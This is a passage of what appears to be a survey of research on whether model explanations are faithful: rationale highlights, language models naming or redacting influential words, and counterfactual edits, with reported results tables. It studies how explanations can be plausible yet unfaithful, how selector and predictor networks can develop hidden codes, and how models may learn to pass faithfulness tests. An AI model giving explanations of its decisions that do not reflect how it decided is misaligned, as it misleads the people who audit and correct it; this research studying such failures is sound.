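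Their remedy, REAL-X, uses a model trained on random fragments as the predictor and adapts only the selector. It classified 93.8% of the digits correctly, and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the highlights of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the highlighted areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best. The EVAL-X figure is the better evidence against leakage, because the radiologists could judge only how informative the highlights would be to a radiologist.

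### What readers assume a highlight does

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), tested whether text models' highlights contain a code for the decision. They trained a classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles with four possible topics, the classifier was right 41% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 35% for FRESH, compared with 25% for guessing. The FRESH result is surprising because its selection step gets no reward for helping the predictor.

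This is weaker evidence than the evidence from single pixels. Positions may be informative for innocent reasons, for example if sports reports tend to put the result first. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the experiment does not prove that the predictor uses the positions. They also tried to predict decisions from the number of commas, full stops, capital letters and similar features. For FRESH, counting these in the highlights instead of the full texts raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points.

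In their other example, which needs no code, they imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector has learned to imitate human highlights. In its training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", but people avoid giving a word like "Iran" as a reason. The selector therefore reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive.

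EVAL-X would probably not detect this, because almost any sentiment model treats "disappointed" as negative. REAL-X does not rule it out either, because its selector also reads the whole review and does well by picking the words its predictor associates most strongly with the right label.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people tend to understand a highlight in one of two ways. They may take it for a summary of everything important in the text, which the selector made without regard to the verdict and the predictor then used to decide. Or they may take it for evidence the model selected to support a verdict it had already reached. The design does not guarantee that either reading is correct. If the selector has already reached a verdict, the highlight is not a neutral summary, and the highlighted words may not be the ones that led to that verdict. For instance, someone who wants to dispute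 a decision on the grounds that the model ignored a product's sturdiness cannot tell from the highlight whether it did.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order in a procedure they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first makes its decision from the full text. The selector then picks some words, and the procedure checks that the predictor makes the same decision from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and the highlights cannot reduce accuracy.

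But the check tests only sufficiency, so the question about Tesla that input reduction cut down to "did" would have passed it. Jacovi and Goldberg also train the predictor on randomly highlighted inputs, which should make such cases rarer. Even so, they claim only that the highlighted words support the verdict, not that those words include everything the predictor used.

### Codes that arise by accident

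*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows, for small recurrent networks and BERT, that the selector and predictor can develop a code even if the data contain no basis for one. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop doesn't predict sentiment. Early in training, the selector happens to highlight a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. A review with a highlighted full stop therefore has a 60% chance of being positive. The predictor learns to lean towards "positive" when it receives a full stop, and the selector can then reduce its loss by highlighting full stops in positive reviews more often.

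One of Liu and colleagues' models highlighted only a full stop in a positive review of a beer's appearance. They admit they cherry-picked this example, but they also offer two broader tests.

In the first test, a selector picked 10% of each review at random, and a predictor learned to judge the beer's aroma from these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little about the aroma. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have partly memorised individual reviews instead of learning a code that works across them.

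The second test is more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained a third network, the attacker, to pick words from a review that make the predictor return the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can find one in any negative review, whereas real praise is harder to find there. The attacker succeeded in a large majority of cases against the standard design.

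The attacker is also used to correct the predictor, which learns during training to give each label a probability of 50% when it sees the attacker's words. This could make the predictor ignore real evidence too, since a negative review may contain some praise. Liu and colleagues argue that this effect is limited. For real praise, ordinary training pushes the probability of "positive" towards 100%, while the correction pushes it towards 50%. Because praise is more common in positive reviews, the probability should settle at 75% or higher.

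With the remedy, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, no better than chance. The highlights also overlapped more with the words people had marked in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, with F1 rising by up to nine points. This overlap measures plausibility, and all the text experiments used a single random seed, so the fall in the attacker's success rate is more relevant.

High accuracy on the task does not rule out this problem. The standard design classified 97.5% of hotel service reviews correctly, but only 34% of the words it highlighted were words that people had also marked.

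Earlier work tried to prevent such codes. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), the selector explicitly predicts the label and uses its prediction to choose the words. An adversary checks that the words left out contain nothing useful for predicting the label. This makes highlights more complete, but the selector still makes a decision of its own. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini instead train their networks directly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Good deletion scores are then less informative, because the networks were trained to achieve them.

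### What the guarantee covers

For the two networks together, the probability of a verdict is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) · p(z | x)

where the sum runs over all possible highlights z. The guarantee applies to p(y | z). Once the selector has chosen a highlight, the rest of the text cannot affect the predictor. But every word of the text can affect p(z | x), the probability that the selector chooses that highlight, and can change the verdict in this way. Liu and colleagues describe the design's advantage as a "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected words certainly contribute nothing to the prediction. That is true of the predictor but not of the whole model.

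Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot show why it selected a particular passage or how the predictor uses it. To find out whether "horror" affected the verdict on a review, you still have to change the word and run both networks again. The selector is itself a neural network that reads the full text, so its choices are hard to explain for the same reasons as an ordinary classifier's.

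This matters for one of the uses Jain and colleagues have in mind, finding out whether a model exploits sensitive information such as gender. Suppose an auditor examines a model that screens job applications and finds no mention of gender in any highlight. The predictor received no mention of gender, but the selector may have used gender to choose the highlights, for example by highlighting men's achievements and women's career gaps.

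## Language models asked to name the words that mattered

Users can ask a language model which words led to its answer, without needing gradients, a second network or access to the weights. But the reply is also generated text, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers therefore have to test these self-explanations from outside the model, often on models that return text but no probabilities.

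### The self-consistency check

An attempt by other researchers in 2023 had asked ChatGPT to state its confidence as a number, so that they could compute the usual deletion scores. The numbers were poorly calibrated, and ChatGPT resisted calling a text positive or negative when information was missing. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, turned this reluctance into a test. For film reviews, it works as follows:

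1. The model classifies a review. The prompt warns that some words may be redacted and offers four answers: "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown".
2. The model names the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". In the listing style, it lists them and a program replaces each one with a redaction marker. In the redaction style, the model rewrites the review with the markers already in place.
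3. In a fresh session, the model classifies the redacted review with the same prompt as in step 1. If it can no longer tell the sentiment, the explanation counts as faithful.

The fresh session matters because a chat model may change its answer only because of what the user asked for earlier in the conversation.

An explanation passes this check only if the model can no longer determine a sentiment once the listed words are removed. Suppose a language model classifies the review of the horror film as negative and lists "runs dry" and "bore". In the remaining text, the actress is still superb and the house wonderful, so the model may well answer "positive". The explanation would then fail, even though the listed words mattered. To pass, the model would have had to list the praise too, although the praise counted against its verdict.

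A model can also pass without identifying the words that mattered. If it redacted the entire review, it would pass every time, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. The score is the share of explanations that pass, and it does not subtract the share that would pass if random words were redacted.

The prompt in step 2 requests the words that determine the sentiment, not the words that determined the model's answer. Madsen and colleagues also tried prompts that referred to "you" or "a human". This hardly affected the largest model's scores, so there is no sign that it used special access to its own decisions when the question was about itself.

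They tested five models from 2023 on film reviews, two kinds of questions about stories, and pairs of texts where the model decides whether one follows from the other. They discarded every example that the model had classified wrongly. The results followed no simple pattern:

- With 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 listed words faithfully for the text pairs and for the simpler of the two story tasks, but not for the film reviews. In the simple stories, a person would need only two words, a name and a place.
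- Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, was far better than every other model at listing the words that mattered in film reviews.
- Falcon, with 40 billion parameters, generally did best at redacting film reviews and the harder stories, but on the simple stories it did worse than its own 7-billion-parameter version.

Madsen and colleagues concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general, because a user cannot know in advance which combination of model, task and style will work. They also warned that failing a faithfulness test is less informative than passing one, since another prompt might have produced a faithful explanation.

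Their answer to the objection about unfamiliar inputs is less convincing. Listing and redacting gave similar results, and they argue that a text the model has redacted itself cannot be unfamiliar to it. But the model inserted the markers only because the prompt told it to, and the same markers appear in both styles, so any confusion the markers cause should affect both.

The method has stayed in use longer than the models it was tested on. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts it to free-text explanations by editing the explanation to support a different answer and giving it to the model in a new session. This measures whether the model follows an explanation it is given, not whether the original explanation was true.

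### Plausible lists from a model that ignored the text

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared the words a model named as important with the words highlighted by attention and gradient methods. They used 300 sentence pairs and about 100 short biographies of medical professionals, whose occupation the model had to identify. They masked the words each method selected and measured how often the predicted label changed, which they call the flip rate.

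Some models barely used the sentence pairs when choosing a label. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of both sentences, Mistral changed its label in 2.3% of cases and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 0.3%. Both models relied on the instructions instead and gave nearly every pair the same label. When Llama 2 was given the correct label and asked to name the words that supported it, its choices still overlapped with the words people had marked at an F1 of about 0.5, compared with 0.27 for random words. A reader would have found these highlights reasonable, but no highlight of the sentences could have been faithful to the model's own answers, because those answers barely depended on the sentences.

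Fayyaz and colleagues regard the near-zero flip rates as a weakness of testing untrained models. If no word affected the model's answer, any list of important words is wrong, and the low rates correctly reflect that. But they cannot show whether the model would name the right words if it had used any. Discarding wrong answers, as Madsen and colleagues did, only partly solves this, because a model that always answers "entailment" is right whenever that is the correct label, and those examples stay in the test.

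Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the models on each task before testing them again. The table gives flip rates on the sentence pairs after this training. Except in the last row, each method could mask no more words than people had marked in the same pair.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 45% | 37% |
| Named by the model (short prompt) | 40% | 55% | 51% |
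| Highest attention | 48% | 61% | 49% |
| Highest gradient | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Marked by people | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| All words | 66% | 63% | 77% |

The words the models named beat random words by 8 to 14 points, but human-marked words did better still for every model, and words chosen by attribution scores usually did too. When Llama 3 could name any number of words, its flip rate rose from 51% to 72%, but only because masking more words changes more answers.

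The results on the biographies are less clear. Before the extra training, masking the words Llama 3 named changed its answer in 45% to 46% of cases, compared with 36% to 41% for words picked by the gradient methods. For Mistral, the gradient methods did better. After training, the methods mostly differed by only a few biographies. According to the paper's abstract, training made both kinds of highlight more faithful, but on the biographies, masking changed the answer less often after training for all three models. Perhaps masking a few words is less likely to change a better-trained classifier's answer.

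### Why a later comparison favoured self-named words

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without extra training. The tasks included classifying the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews and finding signs of forced labour in news articles averaging 945 tokens. They asked for an explanation only when the model had answered correctly, then masked the words it had named step by step and measured how quickly the correct answer lost its lead in probability over the alternative.

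Overall, masking the words the models named reduced the lead at least as effectively as masking the words people had marked, especially within the first 10% of tokens masked. Masking the tokens highlighted by gradient-based methods reduced it more slowly. The highest-scoring of these tokens were often the marker that opens the input, the name of a news agency, a date or a piece of a web address, none of which is evidence. A high score for the opening marker need not be a mistake, since a model may need it to process the text, but it does not help a reader understand why an article counts as evidence of forced labour.

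The ranking procedure probably explains much of the difference between this result and the table above, where human marks, and usually attribution scores, did better than self-named words. A list of named words has no order, so Brandl and Eberle used the deletion test itself to find the most effective words and masked those first. They did the same with the human marks, so that comparison is reasonably fair. For the gradient methods, they used each method's own ranking, which didn't have this advantage. When they masked the self-named words in random order, the sharp early drop disappeared.

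Training may explain some of the remaining difference between the two papers. Fayyaz and colleagues trained their models on correct labels, which could change the words a model relies on without changing the words it names. The papers also used different tasks, and only Fayyaz and colleagues limited every method to the same number of words. There is evidence that these models can often pick out a set of words that contains influential ones, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which of those words mattered most.

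Agreement with people depended heavily on the task. On English film-review sentences, Cohen's kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For articles about excessive overtime, where words such as "hours" are a strong clue, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.48. It was at most 0.17 for the vaguer category "abuse of vulnerability".

### Training models to name the right words

Nobody can write down the true explanation of a model's decision to use as a training example, so in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used deletion to produce a substitute. They found the most influential word in each text by leave-one-out, replacing one word at a time with a redaction marker. They trained two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, to give that word when asked for the most important one. They trained other versions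 to redact the word or to replace it so that the answer would change. On new texts, they counted an explanation as faithful if editing the text to match it changed the model's answer in a fresh session.

On tweets labelled as positive or negative, the share of faithful one-word lists rose from 12% to 30% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 14% to 26% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Training on the correct labels alone had almost no effect. Across both models and three tasks, listing and redacting improved in ten of twelve cases.

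The scores of 30% and 26% are close to the maximum. With two labels, redacting a word reverses the answer only if it pushes the predicted label's probability below one half. If the most influential word cannot do that, no other single word can. In a sample of the training tweets, redacting the most influential word changed the answer in 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, so for most tweets no one-word list could have passed.

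Training in one style also helped in others. A model trained to list words from tweets became better at redacting words and at rewriting tweets to change its own answer. Transfer to new tasks was weaker. After learning to list words from tweets, the larger model gained 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news headlines, but training in the other two styles transferred poorly. When the models could use several words, only the listing style improved consistently at each number of words.

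The models may simply have learned to pass the test. Doi and colleagues argue that the model trained on tweets had not memorised a fixed list of words, because it named words such as "hate" and "not" for sentiment but "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics. However, a model could still learn which words usually matter in each task without any information about its own decisions. The evidence would be more convincing if each model's explanations fitted its own answers better than they fitted the other model's.

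A newer experiment comes closer to this by working out separately for each model which words affect it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and rewarded free-text explanations for mentioning an inserted word if and only if it had changed the answer. In their example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and adding "secretly" changes the answer from being helpful to taking credit. Training raised the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it from near zero to as much as 0.66 in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters.

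Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models became about equally good at that, but their explanations still left out the influential words. So a model's answer to one question can accurately identify what influenced it, while its answer to another omits that information. Only Llama's training on inserted words carried over to cases where the influence was an opinion stated by the user, and the effect was weak.

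### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests of this kind do not measure faithfulness. The tests change the input and compare outputs, without examining how the model produced either the answer or the explanation, which may come from different processes. For example, a model might classify a review by one process and then name "dreadful" because people usually give such words as reasons. If "dreadful" also happened to affect the classification, the explanation would pass. They therefore call self-consistency "necessary, but not sufficient" for faithfulness.

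They ran several existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave widely differing results for the same models and data. The tests are therefore not interchangeable, though some may still measure part of faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation, then compares the two. If "dreadful" decided the answer but the explanation depended mainly on the film's title, the score is low. They still call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, and present it as only a small step towards the model's inner workings. It needs no specially written inputs, but SHAP masks random parts of the input, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs remains.

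How much the objection matters depends on what an explanation is meant to show. Redacting words and running the model again tests which parts of the input mattered, but not how the model processed them. If the answer changes, and the redaction markers themselves didn't cause the change, then the redacted words had an effect, however the model came to name them. If a highlight is meant to show only that certain words mattered, the test can therefore support it. A free-text explanation usually also describes a line of reasoning, which the test cannot confirm.

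Madsen and colleagues also point out that if a model imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains, its explanations will match its behaviour even if it has no access to its own workings. But such explanations will fail when the model decides for unusual reasons, as the toy classifier did with "horror", and those are the reasons an auditor most needs to find. A high average score on ordinary reviews cannot rule out such failures.

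One could also reply that self-explanations help an observer predict a model's other answers, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports for current models. That makes them informative about behaviour, but the evidence still comes from the model's outputs.

### Highlights that let a reader refute a decision

A highlight may be useful even if the objection is right. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) describes a hypothetical moderation system that removes a comment for containing a personal attack. The free-text explanation, that the comment uses a certain swear word and this is a personal attack, sounds reasonable. But the highlight quotes the comment, which uses the swear word to describe some great barbecue, so the reader can see at once that the decision is wrong.

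Elbakian and Carton call an explanation internally faithful if it reflects how the model decided, and externally faithful if a mistake in the explanation is a sign of a mistake in the decision. They concede that asking a model for quotations does not ensure internal faithfulness, but argue that a reader who wants to check a decision needs only external faithfulness.

Their example works partly because the highlight quotes the whole comment. Highlighting only the swear word would mislead the reader as badly as the free text does. The advantage therefore comes from showing enough of the original for the reader to judge it. Many deletion tests favour sparse highlights, which may not show enough.

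Elbakian and Carton tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets with human-marked evidence. On three of the datasets, the models returned at least one genuine quotation in more than 95% of cases. On articles about clinical trials, GPT-4 returned none in 40% of cases and Gemini returned none in 25%. The table gives F1 scores for how well the quotations matched the human-marked evidence, separately for right and wrong answers.

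| Task | GPT-4, right | GPT-4, wrong | Gemini, right | Gemini, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Scientific claims | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Clinical trials | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Reading questions | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Health questions | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On the first two tasks, bad quotations were a strong sign of a wrong answer. Part of that link probably comes from how the quotations were scored. People marked evidence only in comments that really were attacks, so if a model wrongly labels a harmless comment an attack, anything it quotes counts as wrong. On the last two tasks, the quality of the quotations had little or no relation to whether the answer was right.

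Elbakian and Carton then asked whether the wrong answers came from missing the evidence or from misunderstanding it. They checked whether the model had quoted most of the evidence that people had marked, and whether it answered correctly when the prompt supplied that evidence. In 60% of GPT-4's errors about personal attacks, it had found the evidence and still answered wrongly when the prompt pointed it out. In 60% of its errors about scientific claims, it had also found the evidence, but it answered correctly once the prompt pointed it out. They attribute these errors to misleading passages that GPT-4 had quoted along with the evidence. A reader has a good chance of catching both kinds of error because the highlight includes the relevant passage.

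On the health questions, by contrast, 73% of GPT-4's errors were cases where the model had missed most of the marked evidence but answered correctly once given that evidence. A reader who sees only the highlight cannot refute such a decision, because the passage that contradicts it is elsewhere in the document.

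## Language models asked to rewrite the input until the answer changes

People who dispute a decision often want to know what would have changed it. A language model can answer by editing the input until it predicts that its own answer would change. Researchers call the edited text a counterfactual self-explanation. Anyone can test it by giving the edited text to the same model in a fresh session and checking whether the answer changes.

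Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this check on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative and decided whether one sentence follows from another. Both sets of texts came from ERASER, where people had already marked the evidence. Each model labelled a text, tried to change the label with as few edits as possible, and then labelled the edited version.

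Kalyvas and colleagues tried three prompts for the editing step. The baseline prompt gives the model the text and its label and asks for an edit that would make "the classifier" predict the opposite. With the chat-history prompt, the model edits the text in the same conversation where it labelled the text. The rationale-guided prompt asks the model to list the words that caused the label, then change only some of them.

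They scored the edits in three main ways:

flip rate = edited texts that get a different label / all edited texts

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

overlap with human highlights = changes inside the highlights / all changes

Edit distance counts insertions, deletions and replacements. Closeness is a stand-in for minimality, which strictly means that no smaller edit would have changed the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim that their models' edits are minimal in this sense. But they also call the flip rate "faithfulness", which is too generous, because an edit can flip the answer without showing what the model based its decision on.

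### Three edits of one review

The toy classifier can't write explanations, but we can run it on three edits of the horror-film review. The review has 30 words and a sum of −1.5.

| Edit | Words changed | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Horror film" becomes "ghost story" | 2 | +0.1 | positive, 52% |
| The whole review becomes "Superb acting, wonderful sets and an ending that is a triumph" | nearly all | +3.5 | positive, 97% |
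| "A bore" becomes "a delight" | 1 | −1.2 | negative, 77% |

Changing the genre is the most informative edit, since it flips the verdict and identifies the word that counted most against the film. The complete rewrite also flips the verdict, but it would do so for almost any sentiment classifier, and it doesn't show that two words would have been enough. The new ending sounds the most reasonable but is wrong, and a reader who believed it would think that a better ending could have made the verdict positive.

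Language models make the same kind of mistake. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters correctly worked out that a parcel of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the initial 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but in a fresh session the model answered 26. When simply asked to revise such problems, none of the seven models tested gave the requested answer to its own revision more than 13% of the time. When the models first had to name the parts of the problem behind their answer, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters exceeded 70%, but no other model exceeded 10%.

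After the plain request, the same Mistral model gave the requested answer to 86% of its revised problems when the earlier conversation was still in its context, and to 0% in a fresh session. The earlier conversation contained the requested answer.

### Larger models flip more of their own answers

These are the flip rates that Kalyvas and colleagues obtained with the baseline prompt:

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
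|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all combinations of model, task and prompt, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate. In a regression controlling for task, model family and prompt, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

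The gains behind that 12-point average shrink as models get larger. On film reviews, Llama's flip rate rose 77 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is three doublings, and less than 3 points over roughly the next three doublings. Because a flip rate cannot exceed 100%, the average is little help in predicting the flip rates of models larger than these.

The flip rate alone also doesn't show why the smallest models failed. The 1-billion-parameter Llama changed about half of the text on average, yet gave 97% of the reviews the same label as before. Perhaps it could not write a review with the opposite sentiment, or its label hardly depended on the review, as with some of the models Fayyaz and colleagues tested on sentence pairs.

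Overlap with human highlights also rose with model size, from about 0.3 for the smallest models to between 0.5 and 0.6 for the largest. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. I don't think that follows, because overlap with human highlights measures plausibility. Kalyvas and colleagues also don't report how much overlap random edits would produce.

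They also conclude that the rationale-guided prompt makes explanations look better while making them less faithful. It produced the closest edits and the highest overlap in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, but its average flip rate was 63%, better than the baseline's 62% and worse than the chat-history prompt's 65%. The conclusion fits the Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters better, since the rationale-guided prompt had a lower flip rate than the baseline in all six comparisons, by up to 11 points.

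### How far away the nearest flip is

With ordinary text, nobody can try every possible edit to find the smallest one that changes a model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using descriptions with only a few features. In one task, a model used a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The model judged all 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers could look up, for any house, the most similar one that received the opposite answer.

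They measured the distance between two houses by taking the difference in each feature as a share of its full range and averaging the four shares. One extra bedroom, on a scale from one to five, is a quarter of the range and therefore a distance of 0.06. For an edit that flips the answer,

excess distance = distance to the edited house − distance to the nearest flip

The study tested seven models released by April 2025. When the prompt asked only for a house that would have received the opposite answer, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but with an average excess distance of 0.42. When the answer had to change from "below" to "above" $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. Such an example shows that big houses cost more, but almost nothing about the point at which o3's answer changes.

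When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the excess distance of o3's successful edits fell to 0.01, but only 40% of its edits still flipped the answer. Across all models and three tasks, flip rates with this prompt ranged from 10% to 67%. The models found the smallest possible edit that flipped the answer in 15% of cases on average, and no model did so in more than 32% of cases on any task.

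These failures may be worse than the oversized edits. Mayne and colleagues imagine a doctor who asks a model what would have made it rate a patient's risk of heart disease as low. If the model gives a blood pressure at which it would still have rated the risk as high, the doctor is left with a false belief about the model.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed edits. On a task about incomes, 91% of Llama 3.3's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable answers were not the cause, at least for that model. Arithmetic was not the cause either, since o3 always picked the closest of four houses correctly. The models did not seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 written reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, none considered how the model itself would judge the edited house, and they often referred to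 the boundary of some outside model. Such traces may not reflect what the model computed. But telling the model to predict its own answers step by step raised its flip rate only from 21% to 23%.

The high flip rates and close edits that Kalyvas and colleagues report do not necessarily contradict this trade-off between flipping the answer and editing little. Their prompts all asked for minimal changes, and Qwen 72B still flipped the answer for 94% of the reviews. However, its baseline edits had an average closeness of 0.78, so it changed about a fifth of each review, and nobody knows how much of that was necessary. These edits may overshoot, as o3's did when it was free to choose any house.

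Their data also contain some signs of the trade-off. With the rationale-guided prompt, closeness for Qwen 72B's reviews rose to 0.89 while the flip rate fell to 83%, but Llama 70B improved on both measures. The trade-off may therefore exist in some models, but these results don't show how general it is.

The two papers' findings about model size are also compatible. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and Kalyvas and colleagues saw most of the gain below that size. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to flip more answers, but in their main results the larger model of a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons.

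### Edits found by search or by training

Earlier methods did not rely on a model's knowledge of itself. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a separate editor model to fill gaps in a text to fit a given label. The procedure blanks out the words with the highest gradient scores, generates up to 180 candidate edits in a round, runs them through the classifier and stops once one flips the prediction. On film reviews, it flipped every prediction and changed 17% of the words on average. With an untrained editor, it still flipped over 99% of the predictions but had to change 36% of the words.

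One edit changed the rating at the end of a review full of praise from "7/10" to "4/10", and that was enough to make the classifier call the review negative. This suggested that the classifier relied on ratings. Ross and colleagues then examined about 900 small edits and found further support. To make predictions negative, the procedure removed high ratings and words such as "enjoyable" unusually often.

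Training can also improve the edits that language models write themselves. Doi and colleagues, whose work on word lists appeared in the previous section, also trained their models to flip an answer by changing one word. They fixed the number of words because a model that can change any number of them can pass the test unfairly. The flip rate rose in five of the six combinations of two models and three tasks. For the 13-billion-parameter model on tweets, it rose from 30% to 60%.

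Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, trained models to manage this trade-off in seven languages. They had models with 4 to 12 billion parameters write several edits of each text, scored the edits on flipping the answer and staying close to the original, and trained each model to prefer its best edit to its worst. Training raised the flip rate by an average of 13% in relative terms over prompting alone, and the edits stayed about as similar in meaning to the originals. One model flipped more answers by rewriting heavily when closeness was left out of the score, and made smaller edits that failed more often to change the answer when flipping was left out.

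Wang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes largely from relying on prompts that do not control the size of the edit. That may be partly right, but they did not know the smallest edit that would change each answer, so the training may have improved the models' editing without teaching them where their own decision boundaries lie. The training also changes the model that the edits are supposed to explain. They report that it still classifies as well as before, but a model can keep its accuracy while relying on different words.

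### What a flip establishes

If the edited text gets a different answer in a fresh session, the edit was enough to change the answer, however the model came up with the edit. But if the edit changed several words, we can't tell from the new answer alone which changes were needed. Someone would have to undo them one at a time to find out.

A flip also does not show that the edited words were the basis of the original answer. An edit removes some words and adds others, and the added words may cause most of the change in the prediction, as "triumph" did when it replaced "bore" in the toy review. Several different edits may also flip the same prediction, in which case a flip does not show which edit, if any, changed the words the prediction depended on. Ross and colleagues compared their method's edits with human edits on 76 reviews where both flipped the prediction. On average, the method changed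 only 30% of the original words that people had changed.

Finally, the model may have written the edit from general knowledge of the task, without using information about its own processing. In the example Kalyvas and colleagues give in their baseline prompt, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". An English speaker who had never seen the model could have written this edit, and it would flip the answer of any competent sentiment classifier. The prompt also does not tell the model that it is itself the classifier. Larger models are presumably better at both writing and recognising a convincing positive review, which could produce the correlation with size without any self-knowledge.

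One way to check would be to compare how often Qwen's edits flip Qwen's answers with how often they flip Llama's, but Kalyvas and colleagues do not report this. Finding the smallest edit that flips an answer is harder to do with general knowledge alone, because knowing that larger houses cost more gives the direction of the edit but not the point at which a particular model changes its answer.

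## Summaries that replace the input

A developer can have one model condense a text and a second model answer from the condensed version alone. The rewriting then comes before the answer, whereas a language model that edits a text to change its own answer has usually answered already. Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) built such a two-model system, SuQA, in *Summarize-then-Answer*, for questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They wanted explanations that are shorter than copied sentences and make sense on their own.

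### Two models and one summary

Let q be the question, p the paragraphs, e the summary and a the answer. The summariser, with weights π, writes the summary it considers most probable:

e = argmax p_π(e′ | q, p)

The answerer, with weights φ, then gives the answer it considers most probable from the question and the summary:

a = argmax p_φ(a′ | q, e)

The paragraphs p do not appear in the second equation, so the answerer cannot consult them.

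One of Inoue and colleagues' questions is which novel inspired the film in which Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa. A highlight has to include two sentences from the source. The first begins "His film roles include" and lists five roles, one of them Billy Costa in *The Golden Compass*. The second describes that film as a 2007 British-American fantasy adventure based on *Northern Lights*, the first novel in a trilogy by Philip Pullman. Anyone reading only the highlight has to guess who "his" refers to and ignore the other four roles.

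SuQA's 17-word summary is "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in The Golden Compass ..." From this, the answerer correctly gives *Northern Lights*.

### How the summariser learns

People had written condensed explanations for only 2,379 of the roughly 90,000 training questions, so Inoue and colleagues trained the summariser in three stages:

1. They started from a model that had already learned to summarise news articles.
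2. They trained it on the 2,379 human-written explanations.
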